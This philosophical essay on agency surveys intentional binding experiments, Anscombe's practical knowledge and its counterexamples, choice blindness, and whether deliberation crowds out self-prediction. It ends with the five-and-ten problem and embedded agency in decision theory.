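When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the person's hand twitch instead, the twitch seemed to come 27 milliseconds earlier and the tone 31 milliseconds later, so the perceived gap grew by 58 milliseconds. A harmless click from the magnet hardly changed the gap. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain ties intentional actions to their effects, and suggested that a forward model might be involved. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* (Desantis, Hughes and Waszak, 2012) later cast doubt on the forward model's role, because binding didn't depend on whether people could predict which effect their action would have.

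Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional binding without intentional action*, questioned whether binding requires an intention. Volunteers in virtual reality estimated the time between a button press and a tone. They either pressed a virtual button themselves, kept still while a virtual hand pressed it and they felt the same vibration on their finger, or watched the button go down by itself. Binding was equally strong whether they pressed the button or only watched the hand do it, and weaker when no hand appeared. Yet people reported a stronger sense of agency when they had pressed it themselves. Suzuki and colleagues concluded that people perceive any two events as closer together in time when they take one to cause the other.

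In *Intentional binding*, Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) repeated the experiment three times, with 26 people each time, and got a different result. The table gives the average estimated gap in milliseconds. A shorter gap means stronger binding.

| Experiment | Pressed the button | Watched a hand press it | Button moved by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals grouped by length | 271 | 335 | 308 |
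| Intervals in random order | 315 | 351 | 346 |
| Random order, with recordings of the person's own hand | 378 | 410 | 411 |

Binding was always strongest when people actually pressed the button. Wiesing and Zimmermann had suspected that the original study missed this difference because guesses drifted towards the average interval, but their own data didn't confirm this. They now suspect the hand-tracking equipment. They conclude that intention matters, though the experiment can't quite establish this. In the NeuroBanter blog post *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), one of the original researchers acknowledges that people who press the button also feel their arm move. That feeling could account for the extra binding.

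*Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (2025) separated intention from movement. A device read one participant's brain activity and closed the participant's hand by stimulating the muscles. The researchers could also close the hand when the participant hadn't intended it, or block the movement when the participant had. Intention and movement seemed closer in time when they occurred together than when either occurred alone. Neither removing the intention nor blocking the movement affected when the tone that followed seemed to happen. This is a single case, but it suggests that intention may affect how people perceive their own movements without linking those movements to their effects.

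So binding is not a reliable sign that somebody acted intentionally. Nor is a feeling of agency, because people can be wrong about what they have caused. Haggard and colleagues mention patients with schizophrenia who attribute their own actions to outside forces. A patient who lifts a cup and believes that somebody else is moving his arm has still lifted it, so his body can monitor and guide a movement that he doesn't recognise as his own.

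### Is a thermostat's feedback enough?

A thermostat has a target, a reading, a comparison and a correction. Either it is an agent, or feedback control isn't enough.

Tomasello uses thermostats and self-driving cars as models of how agency works, but he doesn't think every organism that responds to its surroundings is an agent. According to emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution*, a summary of his book, he places the tiny worm *C. elegans* below the lowest level of agency. He excludes some organisms because natural selection has already fixed their responses to predictable events, so they have nothing to decide. This is hard to reconcile with the thermostat model, because switching a boiler on or off looks rather like a lizard's choice between acting and not acting, and a worm is surely no worse a candidate for agency than a thermostat. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*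 also says there is no good reason to start with reptiles, given how flexibly fish and many invertebrates behave.

Adding more monitoring doesn't solve the problem. A thermostat that also checked whether the boiler had lit would be monitoring its own output, but few people would be much more inclined to call it an agent. Requiring agents to monitor their own movement through space would exclude bacteria, which cannot sense theirs. Requiring agents to monitor their own decisions would exclude squirrels and one-year-old children, if Tomasello is right about them. A company could easily meet that requirement by having its board review past decisions, even though it has no feelings of uncertainty or sense of agency.

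An agent does seem to need some feedback, though not every action can be corrected while it is happening. A dart player's arm moves too fast for her to correct much of the throw, and she can't change the dart's path once she lets go. But she sees where it lands and aims differently next time. A toy car that drives the same route whatever it bumps into can't distinguish success from failure, and it is hard to see what would make any outcome its goal.

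The thermostat can't respond when its correction doesn't work. If the boiler breaks, it keeps calling for heat indefinitely. A vacuum cleaner that finds a doorway blocked can plan another route, and a language-model agent whose repair fails the tests can try a different one. Even a bacterium changes direction sooner when it is moving away from food. But an engineer could give the thermostat a backup heater that came on whenever the boiler failed. Anyone who still denies that this device is an agent must be relying on something other than monitoring, such as the fact that somebody else chose its target.

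## Must an agent know what it is doing?

A body can guide a movement without the person knowing about it, as when someone reading on a train keeps her balance. Anscombe held that intentional actions are different, because someone who does something intentionally knows that she is doing it without observing herself. Anscombe called this *practical knowledge*.

### Knowing without looking

Suppose someone asks a man why he is sawing a plank, and he replies that he didn't know he was sawing one. It would be hard to understand him. He could easily be unaware that the plank is oak, but then he isn't sawing oak intentionally.

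A movement isn't intentional just because the person knows about it without observation. People know without looking how their legs are bent, and they know about the jerk that sometimes comes as they fall asleep. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks 2004) adds the case of someone who falls because he is dizzy. He may feel that he is falling and that dizziness is the cause, but he doesn't fall intentionally.

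Anscombe thought that practical knowledge also relates differently to the facts. In her example, a man buys the things on his shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* that if list and basket don't match, the detective corrects his list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket. Practical knowledge is like the shopper's list. Borrowing a phrase from Thomas Aquinas, Anscombe called such knowledge "the cause of what it understands".

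Schwenkler, in *Understanding 'Practical Knowledge'*, takes "practical knowledge" to mean that people use their knowledge of what they are doing to guide the action. A man who means to buy butter and notices that he has picked up margarine will put it back. If he had only wanted to see what was on the shelf, he would correct his belief about what he was holding. Schwenkler argues, against Anscombe, that practical knowledge can therefore depend on the senses. This seems right. A cook has to look at the pan to know that she is browning the onions and not burning them, but she uses what she sees to keep browning them.

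Philosophers disagree about what justifies people's knowledge of what they are doing when it doesn't come from the senses. Sarah Paul thinks people infer what they are doing from what they decided to do. Others hold that people are entitled to beliefs about their own actions without evidence, much as they may be entitled to beliefs about their own minds. Lam (2026), in *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge*, objects that the key argument for this view doesn't prove that the entitlement exists or explain where it comes from.

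### From the arm to the household

If we keep asking Anscombe's man at the pump "Why?", his answers put the things he is doing in order. He is moving his arm to work the pump, working the pump to fill the tank, and filling the tank to poison the household, which includes the leaders of a murderous regime. He is poisoning them so that better people will come to power.

Thompson points out that someone planning the murder would go through these steps in reverse, starting with the change of government and ending with the arm. Other true descriptions of what the man is doing are not among these steps. For example, his arm is casting a face-like shadow on some rocks. He is also contracting certain muscles, but *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life, notes that he may not realise it.

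On Anscombe's view, the man must know what he is doing intentionally. If he is intentionally poisoning the household, he must know that he is poisoning them, not just that he is moving his arm. She required much less knowledge about the change of government, which lies in the future. He needn't know that better people will take over, but he can't be pumping for that purpose if he accepts that pumping won't bring it about.

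The further along the chain we go, the more can go wrong without the man noticing. If there is a hole in the pipe round the corner, he is still moving his arm and working the pump, but he isn't filling the tank or poisoning anybody. Or he may have chosen the wrong pump and be filling the tank of another house. Anscombe said that in some cases like these the mistake lies in what the person does, not in what he judges, as when someone says "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. Schwenkler replies that the man at the broken pipe also has a false belief about what he is doing. Anscombe claimed only that such failures are rare for an action's "more immediate descriptions", so even she seems to have thought people more reliable about their own movements than about the further effects of those movements.

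### Ten carbon copies

The best-known counterexample to Anscombe's claim comes from Davidson. Before photocopiers, people copied a page as they wrote it by putting carbon paper between the sheets and pressing hard. Davidson imagined a writer trying to make ten legible copies this way. The writer doubts that the pressure is reaching the last sheet, so he neither knows nor confidently believes that he is making ten. But Davidson wrote that if the writer is making ten, he is certainly doing it intentionally.

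Davidson still thought that anyone who acts must know what he is doing under at least one description. The man, for example, knows that he is writing. Speaks quotes a similar proposal from the philosopher Kieran Setiya, which requires only that the person do something in the belief that he is doing it. Speaks accepts this but points out that we can't use it to tell which of a person's actions are intentional. Someone who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar meets the condition because he believes he is turning on the light, but he doesn't alert the burglar intentionally.

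Setiya later proposed that the person need only become more confident that he is doing the thing. Suppose the man thinks there is a 60% chance that he is making ten copies. This is too low for knowledge, but far higher than it would be if he weren't trying. The proposal fits this case well, though its requirement is very weak. Buying a lottery ticket also makes people slightly more confident that they will win, but those who win don't do so intentionally.

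Thompson defended Anscombe in a 2011 essay by distinguishing what someone is doing from what he has done. A stone can be rolling to the bottom of a hill even if somebody catches it halfway. Likewise, a man can be making ten copies even if he never finishes. Normally he could check the last sheet and, if it was blank, start again. Checking and starting again would be part of making ten copies, so he could know throughout that he was making them. If he had only one attempt and couldn't check, Thompson thought, he would be like someone who buys a lottery ticket, and his success would not be the sort of intentional action Anscombe was describing.

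Thompson is right about the ordinary case, but the lottery comparison doesn't seem to fit the man with one attempt, because he can improve his chances by pressing harder, which no lottery player can do. A basketball player who makes seven free throws out of ten scores intentionally when the ball goes in, even though she couldn't have been sure it would. Piñeros Glasscock reports in *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity* that people in his own surveys generally said that someone in this kind of case acts intentionally without knowing it, although he doesn't readily share their intuition.

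Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis, in *Essentially Intentional Action*, describe a case that is harder to dismiss. A man goes out on a pitch-black night to refill his house's water supply. He knows how to work the pump, and his landlord has told him, truthfully, that it is working. But the landlord often lies, so the man doesn't know that the pump is working. He is refilling the supply intentionally without knowing that he is refilling it. Thompson's distinction doesn't help here, because the man could not begin to refill the supply with a broken pump. He also isn't relying on a lucky shot, since he is using a working pump in the usual way.

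Paul's example of an absent-minded driver is less clear. The driver signals a left turn out of habit, without realising it. A defender of Anscombe could say that the driver unconsciously knows she is signalling, as people know many things they aren't thinking about. But as Paul describes the case, the driver would have to look at the dashboard to find out.

### Sisyphus and the dirty water

Piñeros Glasscock's own argument, published in 2020, doesn't rely on judgements about unusual cases like these. He adapted it from one that the philosopher Timothy Williamson had used to show that people can feel cold without being in a position to know it. In Piñeros Glasscock's version, Hades orders Sisyphus to mop the floors of the Underworld with river water that is clean at noon and gets steadily dirtier. By midnight it is much filthier than the floors. Sisyphus keeps mopping all day and gradually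 becomes less sure that he is cleaning anything. The argument runs as follows:

1. At noon, Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors.
2. If people always know what they are intentionally doing, he knows that he is intentionally cleaning them.
3. He can't tell the situation at one moment from the situation a millisecond later. If he knows at one moment that he is intentionally cleaning the floors, he must therefore still be doing so a millisecond later. Otherwise his belief would have been too close to false to count as knowledge.
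4. So he is intentionally cleaning them a millisecond after noon. By step 2 he knows this too, and by step 3 he is still cleaning them a millisecond after that.

After about 43 million repetitions, we conclude that Sisyphus is cleaning the floors at midnight, even though he is actually making them dirtier. Piñeros Glasscock rejects step 2.

Step 3 depends on the idea that knowledge requires a *margin for error*. Suppose a traveller in a district full of fake barns happens to point at the only real one and says "That's a barn". He is right, but many philosophers think he doesn't know it, because he could easily have pointed at a fake. Some reject the principle, but Piñeros Glasscock argues that rejecting it has serious drawbacks.

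Actions might be an exception. Blog of the APA's *Comment on Action and Luminosity* (2018) presents a doubt that Antonia Peacocke raised about an earlier version of the argument. Paying attention to what one is doing may help one succeed in doing it, whereas checking whether one feels cold doesn't normally make one colder. Piñeros Glasscock addresses this doubt with an example in which Sisyphus concentrates fully all day.

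Beddor and Pavese, in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, accept the argument but propose a weaker requirement. Sisyphus must know that he is cleaning the floors, but not that he is cleaning them *intentionally*. It then follows only that he is cleaning them a millisecond later, perhaps unintentionally, so the argument can't be repeated for the next millisecond. Oddly, this means there must be a last millisecond at which Sisyphus is cleaning the floors intentionally. He then goes on cleaning them for a moment in exactly the same way, but unintentionally, because he no longer knows that he is cleaning them.

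The weaker requirement also works only if no action is intentional by its nature. Anscombe thought that some actions were, such as greeting people. Beddor and Pavese admit that if she was right, the same argument can be made against this requirement too. Suppose Diogenes greets the newly dead once a minute, heartily in the morning and then less and less warmly until at midnight he doesn't greet them at all. If every greeting is intentional and he always knows when he is greeting someone, the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that he greets the last arrival.

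Beddor and Pavese reply that people can greet each other by accident. In their example, a taxi driver tells Glen, who is visiting a foreign country, that people there wave with the left hand. In fact they wave with the right, and waving with the left is an insult. Glen means to wave at an acquaintance with his left hand, but mixes up his hands and waves with his right. They conclude that Glen has greeted the acquaintance, but not intentionally.

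Even if they are right about Glen, Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis answer, nobody can greet someone *intentionally* by accident. It makes no sense to apologise for walking intentionally by saying that one had only meant to walk. They therefore count "greeting someone intentionally" as an action that is always intentional, and restart the argument with it. In the abstract of a later paper, listed on PhilPeople, Piñeros Glasscock says that his argument doesn't need actions of this kind.

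One reason Beddor and Pavese insist on knowledge is that it seems to explain why lucky successes aren't intentional. In one of their examples, Fred has to type a ten-digit code to stop a nuclear reactor exploding. He doesn't know the code, types the first digits that come into his head, and gets it right. If each digit is random, his chance of doing so is one in ten billion. They say Fred didn't type the correct code intentionally because he wasn't in control of whether he typed it, and that control requires knowing what one is doing. Carter and Shepherd, in *Intentional action and knowledge-centred theories of control*, argue against explaining control this way. A simpler explanation is that Fred didn't know *how* to get the code right. The man at the pump in the dark knows how to refill the water supply, which is why he can do it intentionally without knowing that he is doing it.

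Piñeros Glasscock suggests that the will may have the function of producing practical knowledge, as perception has the function of producing knowledge of our surroundings, and that either can fail in bad conditions. This is the most plausible position. People who act intentionally usually know what they are doing, and someone who hardly ever knew could not plan or correct her actions very well. But Anscombe's claim has exceptions, and the same kind of argument threatens Davidson's weaker version. Suppose a blindfolded person has taken a drug that slowly stops her finger moving. Shortly before the finger stops, she may still be moving it without knowing that she is, and it is hard to find a more basic description under which she does know what she is doing.

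### Making sense of oneself

Velleman doesn't require knowledge, but he asks for more than Anscombe did in another way. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he argued that people want to understand what they are doing, and that this desire helps to control their actions. In his example, a man walking up Fifth Avenue suddenly can't think what he is doing there, and he stops until he remembers.

This desire lets people make their expectations come true. If a woman expects to get up and make tea but goes to the bathroom instead, she will be puzzled by her own behaviour, so her wish to understand herself gives her an extra motive to make the tea. For Velleman, an intention is roughly an expectation that fulfils itself in this way. A reason for making tea is something that would make sense of doing so, such as her thirst. Velleman later said that the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays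 the agent's part in action. That desire is much the same as the desire to make sense to oneself.

Young children and animals are an obvious difficulty. A dog digs for a bone because it wants the bone, and it would be strange to add that the dog wants its digging to make sense. Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis give the example of a toddler who intentionally takes somebody's computer to get attention, though she has no concept of a computer. They also cite Yair Levy, who argues from research in developmental psychology that even infants have the concept of acting intentionally. That would narrow the gap between infants and adults, but an infant can recognise intentional actions without any interest in explaining her own.

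Velleman can reply that his theory concerns the full-blown action of adults, and that dogs and toddlers are capable of simpler purposeful activity. This restriction is reasonable, but it means that agents in general don't need to aim at self-understanding. Even for adults, the theory seems too strong if it covers everything they do on purpose, since someone can snap at a friend and have no idea why.

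### How well do people know their reasons?

The reasons adults give for what they did may not be the real ones. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments on this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, 52 shoppers said which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked whether it could have influenced them, nearly all denied it.

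In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words, and some people's lists included "ocean" and "moon". When later asked to name a detergent, these people were about twice as likely to name the brand Tide, but they usually said they chose it because it was the best-known detergent or because their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices and explain those choices with general theories of why people do things. In several experiments, outsiders who only read a description of the situation guessed much the same causes as the participants reported.

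Critics have questioned how much these results show. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) pointed out that each participant experienced only one version of the situation, whereas the experimenters discovered the influences by comparing many people. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) argued that the position of the stockings probably had only an indirect effect. If shoppers looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last, they would usually choose the one on the right, and they would be correct to say that they were judging quality.

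Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to make some of people's explanations for their choices demonstrably wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time in about 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even when counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

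Some people justified the choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. Overall, people explained switched choices with about as much detail, emotion and confidence as real ones.

The man's liking for earrings can't have been why he chose a woman without them. But he may have known his reasons when he chose, and forgotten them, or forgotten the face, by the time he was asked. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with a change. For some choices, before people gave their reasons, an interviewer helped them recall in detail how they had decided. With this help, people detected the switch in 80% of cases. This suggests that people can often find out more about their choices than they normally report, but not that their usual explanations are reliable.

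Both experiments raise doubts about whether people know *why* they acted, but not about whether they know *what* they are doing. The shoppers knew that they were picking out stockings, and the people looking at photographs knew that they were pointing at a face. Speaks considers self-deception, in which someone acts intentionally but has false beliefs about his motives, and concludes that Anscombe was wrong if she required people to know why they act. Anscombe's distinction between reasons and causes allows that a shopper who says the stockings felt smoother may still be giving her reason for choosing them, even if their position helped to make them feel that way. The distinction doesn't help with the man who said he liked the earrings, because the face he had chosen had none.

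### What each position requires

The man at the pump shows how far the positions differ. Suppose he intends to poison the household:

| Position | What he must know or believe |
|---|---|
| Anscombe, Thompson | He knows that he is pumping, filling the tank and poisoning the household |
| Beddor and Pavese | The same, but he needn't know that he is doing these things intentionally |
| Piñeros Glasscock | He normally knows these things, but in difficult conditions he may not |
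| Davidson | He knows at least one thing he is doing, such as moving his arm |
| Setiya (later view) | He is more confident that he is poisoning them than he would be if he weren't trying to |
| Velleman | He has a belief about what he is doing that makes sense of it to him |

An agent doesn't have to know which muscles it is using, what shadow its arm is casting or what the next government will be like. An action has endlessly many true descriptions, since each new effect adds another, so an agent that had to know all of them could never act. An agent also can't wait until it has traced every influence on its choice. Shoppers who tried to do that could never choose a pair of stockings.

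Some purposeful behaviour involves no knowledge of this kind. Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis describe a sleepwalker, David, who pulls at the handle of his sister's locked door. He is pulling it to open the door, but he doesn't know that he is doing so, and they deny that he is doing it intentionally. Still, it would be strange to say that the pulling merely happens to David, like a twitch. If a spider can walk without knowing that it is walking, David can pull at the handle without knowing that he is pulling at it.

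## Can an agent know in advance what it will choose?

Someone choosing between red and white wine doesn't yet know which one she will have. An onlooker who has seen her order red on nine evenings out of ten might put the chance of red at 90%. Several philosophers, including Isaac Levi, hold that she can't rationally give red any probability herself until she has decided, a view Levi summed up by saying that deliberation crowds out prediction.

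In 2002, Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separated two versions of the claim:

- *Weak thesis:* while she is choosing, she can't be certain that she will, or won't, take a particular option.
- *Strong thesis:* while she is choosing, she can't give her options any probabilities at all.

Wolfgang Spohn defended the strong thesis in 1977, and Levi later defended both. Levi allowed that other people can predict an agent's choice, and that the agent can predict what she will choose next week.

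### Betting on your own choice

The main arguments for the strong thesis rely on a common way of measuring probabilities. Suppose you would pay at most $7 for a bet that returns $10 if it rains. Your *betting rate* for rain is then 7/10, and by this measure your probability for rain is 0.7.

Spohn argued that nobody has a betting rate for an option she is choosing. Suppose a diner values white wine at $4 less than red, and a friend offers her a bet that costs $10 and returns $15 if she orders white. She should accept, because the $5 gain more than makes up for the wine. If the bet costs $4 and returns $6, she should refuse, because she can gain only $2. Yet the ratio of price to prize is two-thirds in both cases. If the bets were on rain, someone who accepted the larger one should accept the smaller one too, but when the diner bets on her own order, only the net gain matters.

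Levi (2007) argued in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that betting rates would leave her with nothing to decide. Suppose she prefers red, and the bet returns $10 if she orders it. Buying the bet and ordering red leaves her better off at any price below $10, and no worse off at $10. Her betting rate for red is therefore 1, so she must be certain that she will order it. By the weak thesis, white is then no longer an option. The same would happen in every decision, and a rule such as "choose the best option" would never rule anything out. Levi concluded that, to avoid this, she should not assign probabilities to her options.

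Rabinowicz replied that paying $10 for a chance to win $10 is foolish if she has the slightest doubt about ordering red. She is willing to buy the bet and order red together, but that doesn't mean she is willing to buy the bet on its own. In the same way, a driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate without changing lanes. Levi answered that buying the bet and ordering red is a single option under her control, so doubt about ordering red doesn't arise. This explains why she would take the combined option, but not why the price she would pay for the bet shows how likely she thought she was to order red before anyone offered her a bet.

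In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek gives an example of a bet that changes the confidence it is supposed to measure. He is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would probably still be awake at five in the morning. A bet on what one will choose also interferes, by adding a reason to choose it. This seems a decisive objection to both betting arguments, because a bet's failure to measure an agent's confidence accurately doesn't show that the agent has none.

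Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would interfere less with the diner's choice. She agrees on a price for a bet on red without knowing whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. If she has no idea which, the agreement gives her no extra reason to order red or avoid it. On one cautious rule for choosing under uncertainty, she should accept only if the price matches her probability, for example $7 for a $10 prize if she thinks red is 70% likely. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever completely uncertain in this way.

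### Would certainty leave nothing to decide?

Levi's worry about certainty doesn't depend entirely on betting. If the diner is sure that she will choose rationally, and only red is rational, it may seem that she must already be sure she will choose red.

Hájek replies that the agent can be certain she will choose the best option without knowing which option that is. She deliberates to find out, and this takes time. An ideally rational agent might see the answer at once, but then it wouldn't deliberate, so deliberation couldn't prevent it from predicting its choice. He also points out that people can be certain they won't do something and still be able to do it, just as she can order white wine even when she is certain she will order red.

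Some choices also seem to require an agent to assign a probability to what she will choose. If she likes both wines equally and decides by tossing a fair coin, she should put the chance of red at one half before the toss.

Certainty about what one will do is also different from having decided to do it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) gives an extreme case in which neuroscientists implant a chip that lets them control a volunteer's thoughts and behaviour, and tell her that they plan to send her for a walk at lunchtime. She predicts that she will go, but she hasn't yet decided to. The diner's certainty ends her deliberation only if it comes from having settled the question.

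### What use is a forecast of your own choice?

Spohn had a simpler argument, that probabilities for options play no role in the choice. The decision maker picks the act she likes most, "be its probability as it may". Levi agreed that such probabilities were useless in deliberation, though he didn't think they were contradictory in themselves.

Rabinowicz thinks an agent's probabilities for its own choices can be useful. Someone who thinks they are very unlikely to order the fish can save time by not considering it. These probabilities also help to explain why some decisions are unstable, as in the puzzle *Death in Damascus*. A man must be in either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and believes that Death, who predicts people's choices well, is waiting in whichever city he will choose. Suppose he thinks Death is right 90% of the time, and that he is 80% likely to go to Aleppo. The chance that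 Death is in Aleppo is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so Damascus looks safer. But as he begins to favour Damascus, the chance that Death is there rises, and Aleppo looks safer again.

Spohn replied that decision theory was never meant to describe the process of deliberating. This is a fair limit on the theory's scope, but by setting it Spohn concedes that a forecast can matter to the person deliberating.

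The answer also affects which theories of choice are available. Richard Jeffrey's *evidential decision theory* evaluates an act by how likely each outcome is given that act. The usual formula is:

P(outcome | act) = P(outcome and act) / P(act)

If the act has no probability, the right-hand side is undefined. Rabinowicz suggests treating the probability on the left as basic instead of calculating it. Levi accepted that the strong thesis rules out Jeffrey's original version, and counted this against Jeffrey.

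James Joyce rejected the strong thesis but kept part of what motivates it. He argued in 2002 that it is always a fallacy to conclude that one should do something because one is likely to do it. On his view, a deliberating person's beliefs about her own acts help make themselves true. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, adds that these beliefs are so closely tied to the causes of her acts that she can create evidence that outweighs earlier correlations. If she settles on white wine, her record of ordering red is now little evidence of what she will order tonight.

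In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) think much of the dispute is about words. They compare deliberation to an airport arrivals board whose flaps are still turning. Someone could record what the board showed before, but nobody should rely on the board until the flaps stop. Likewise, the diner may remember that she was 70% likely to order red, and it hardly matters whether we still call this her probability.

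In *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, Liu and Price also defend the stronger claim that an agent who is deciding what to do settles what she expects to do by deciding. Suppose the owner of a guest house asks a guest whether she will have toast, and then whether she expects to order toast today. From the guest's point of view, the second question repeats the first, because she answers both by deciding. A phone in her pocket might predict her order from past breakfasts, but only she is responsible for the order. Liu and Price argue that Joyce accepts essentially the same principle under another name.

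The strong thesis therefore seems false if it means that people can't have such probabilities. But a person's prediction that they will do something matters only as evidence about something else, such as where Death is waiting, and is not itself a reason to do it.

### The five-and-ten problem

A computer program can go wrong by reasoning from what it will do to what it should do, even if every step is valid. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a program that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and should simply take the larger. It knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whichever bill it takes. The program works as follows:

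1. Spend a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if the program takes the 5, it gets x dollars, and if it takes the 10, it gets y dollars".
2. If one of these proofs makes x larger than y, take the 5.
3. Otherwise, take the 10.

This looks foolproof, but if the search is long enough, the program always takes the 5.

The explanation depends on how logic treats "if". A statement of the form "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it counts as true whenever A is false. Let P be the statement "if the program takes the 5, it gets 5 dollars, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". The argument then goes:

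1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The program will find it if it searches for long enough.
2. Since 5 is more than 0, the program will take the 5.
3. It will then get 5 dollars, so the first half of P is true. It won't take the 10, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The program can prove this itself, because it knows its own code.
5. By *Löb's theorem*, it follows that P is provable.
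6. The program finds the proof and takes the 5.

Löb's theorem concerns formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. This is surprising because one would expect a reliable system to be able to prove that implication for every P, including false ones. nLab's *Löb's theorem* describes the result as a generalisation of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If P is a contradiction, proving the implication amounts to proving that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove its own consistency could also prove the contradiction, so no consistent system of this kind can do so.

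The proof uses a statement L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P is true". Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of P. We are assuming that if P is provable it is true, so P is true. This shows that if L is provable, P is true, which is equivalent to L. We have therefore proved L, so L is provable and P is true. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove P.

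The program hasn't made a logical mistake. The statement "if it takes the 10, it gets 0" is true, but only because the program doesn't take the 10. "If it takes the 10, it gets a million" is true for the same reason. The program needed to work out what *would* happen if it took the 10, and the logical "if" doesn't capture this.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger for updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends whatever one's earlier self would have committed to doing. Its example is a program that checks a proof supplied from outside and acts on the proof if it is valid. A malicious supplier can mislead the program using only valid proofs.

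### Repairs and their costs

One repair is for the agent to look for the shortest proofs first and choose a bill based on those. This works in the simple case because there is a short proof that taking the 10 gives 10. But misleading proofs can be short too. Making the world's code harder to analyse, without changing what it does, lengthens the straightforward proof but hardly affects the length of the misleading one.

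Replacing proofs with probabilities creates a different problem. If the program is certain that it won't take the 10, the formula for the probability of an outcome given that act becomes 0/0. A little uncertainty avoids this, since there is always some chance that a hardware fault will make the program take the 10, but the answers can still be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that expects to take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It expects going right to end in disaster because it would be malfunctioning, so it always goes left, whatever is on the right.

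Another fix is to make the program try each action occasionally. If it takes the wrong bill once in 100 choices, it loses an average of five cents per choice but learns what each bill is worth. This works only if the program cannot predict when it will experiment. One way to prevent such predictions is to make it take a different action whenever it predicts its choice too confidently, which makes the weak thesis true by design.

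Experiments can use a lot of resources, and some can't be repeated, such as the program switching itself off. They can also be misleading. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a man applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can judge his character. The interviewer might not foresee a single random theft, so stealing could look profitable as an experiment, but the interviewer wouldn't hire someone who steals as a policy.

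More sophisticated reasoning about probability doesn't automatically help. *Logical inductors* are programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. According to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, agents that use them still face the five-and-ten problem, because an agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take.

People have no trouble taking the $10. A woman who knows she will take it may think that she would have to be blind to take the $5, and this odd thought does no harm. Demski and Garrabrant say they don't know how people manage this. The problem therefore shows that self-knowledge is dangerous when combined with certain ways of reasoning about options, but it doesn't show that a good decision maker must not know what it will do.

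### An agent inside its own world

Most theories of choice treat the agent as if it were outside the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant compare such an agent to Alexei, who plays a video game he can hold entirely in his head. He never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Their other character, Emmy, is part of the world she is trying to change and is made of the same kind of material as the rest of it. They call agents like her *embedded*.

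Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't store a fully detailed model of it. A complete model would also have to include Emmy, and therefore the model itself. A model that represented all of her would have to be as big as she is, leaving no room for anything else.

A device with 12 on/off switches has 2¹² = 4,096 possible states. If it uses four switches to represent its own state, they can form only 16 patterns, so most differences between states go unrecorded. If it uses all 12, the model is the device itself. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024) proves more generally that no increase in one part's power to observe, represent or control the rest of a system can give that part a complete representation of the whole.

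This is consistent with the five-and-ten problem, in which the program knows its own code, because a program can contain a compact description of its code without representing every state it will pass through when it runs. It can also know its code without knowing everything that follows from it, just as a person can know the rules of chess without knowing who would win a perfect game. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of ignorance *logical uncertainty*.

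A model can also change what it describes. Suppose someone maps where a new road will go, but the builders look at whatever map they are shown and deliberately build the road somewhere else. No map shown to them can be accurate, however much the mapmaker knows about roads.

### A forecast as slow as the decision

An agent could forecast its choice exactly by running through its own decision procedure. If the procedure takes an hour, so does the forecast, and the agent could have decided in that time. If the procedure includes making the forecast, it never finishes, because each forecast requires another. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar endless loop between two agents that each try to run the other's program.

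An agent can often use a shortcut to predict its choice. A diner can predict, without going through the whole menu, that she won't order petrol. But no shortcut is always right. A program could be written to request a forecast of whether it will choose 5 or 10, and then choose the other number. Any forecast it receives will be wrong, and if it receives none, it will never choose. Someone with a faster computer could still work out what the program will do, as long as she doesn't give it her answer.

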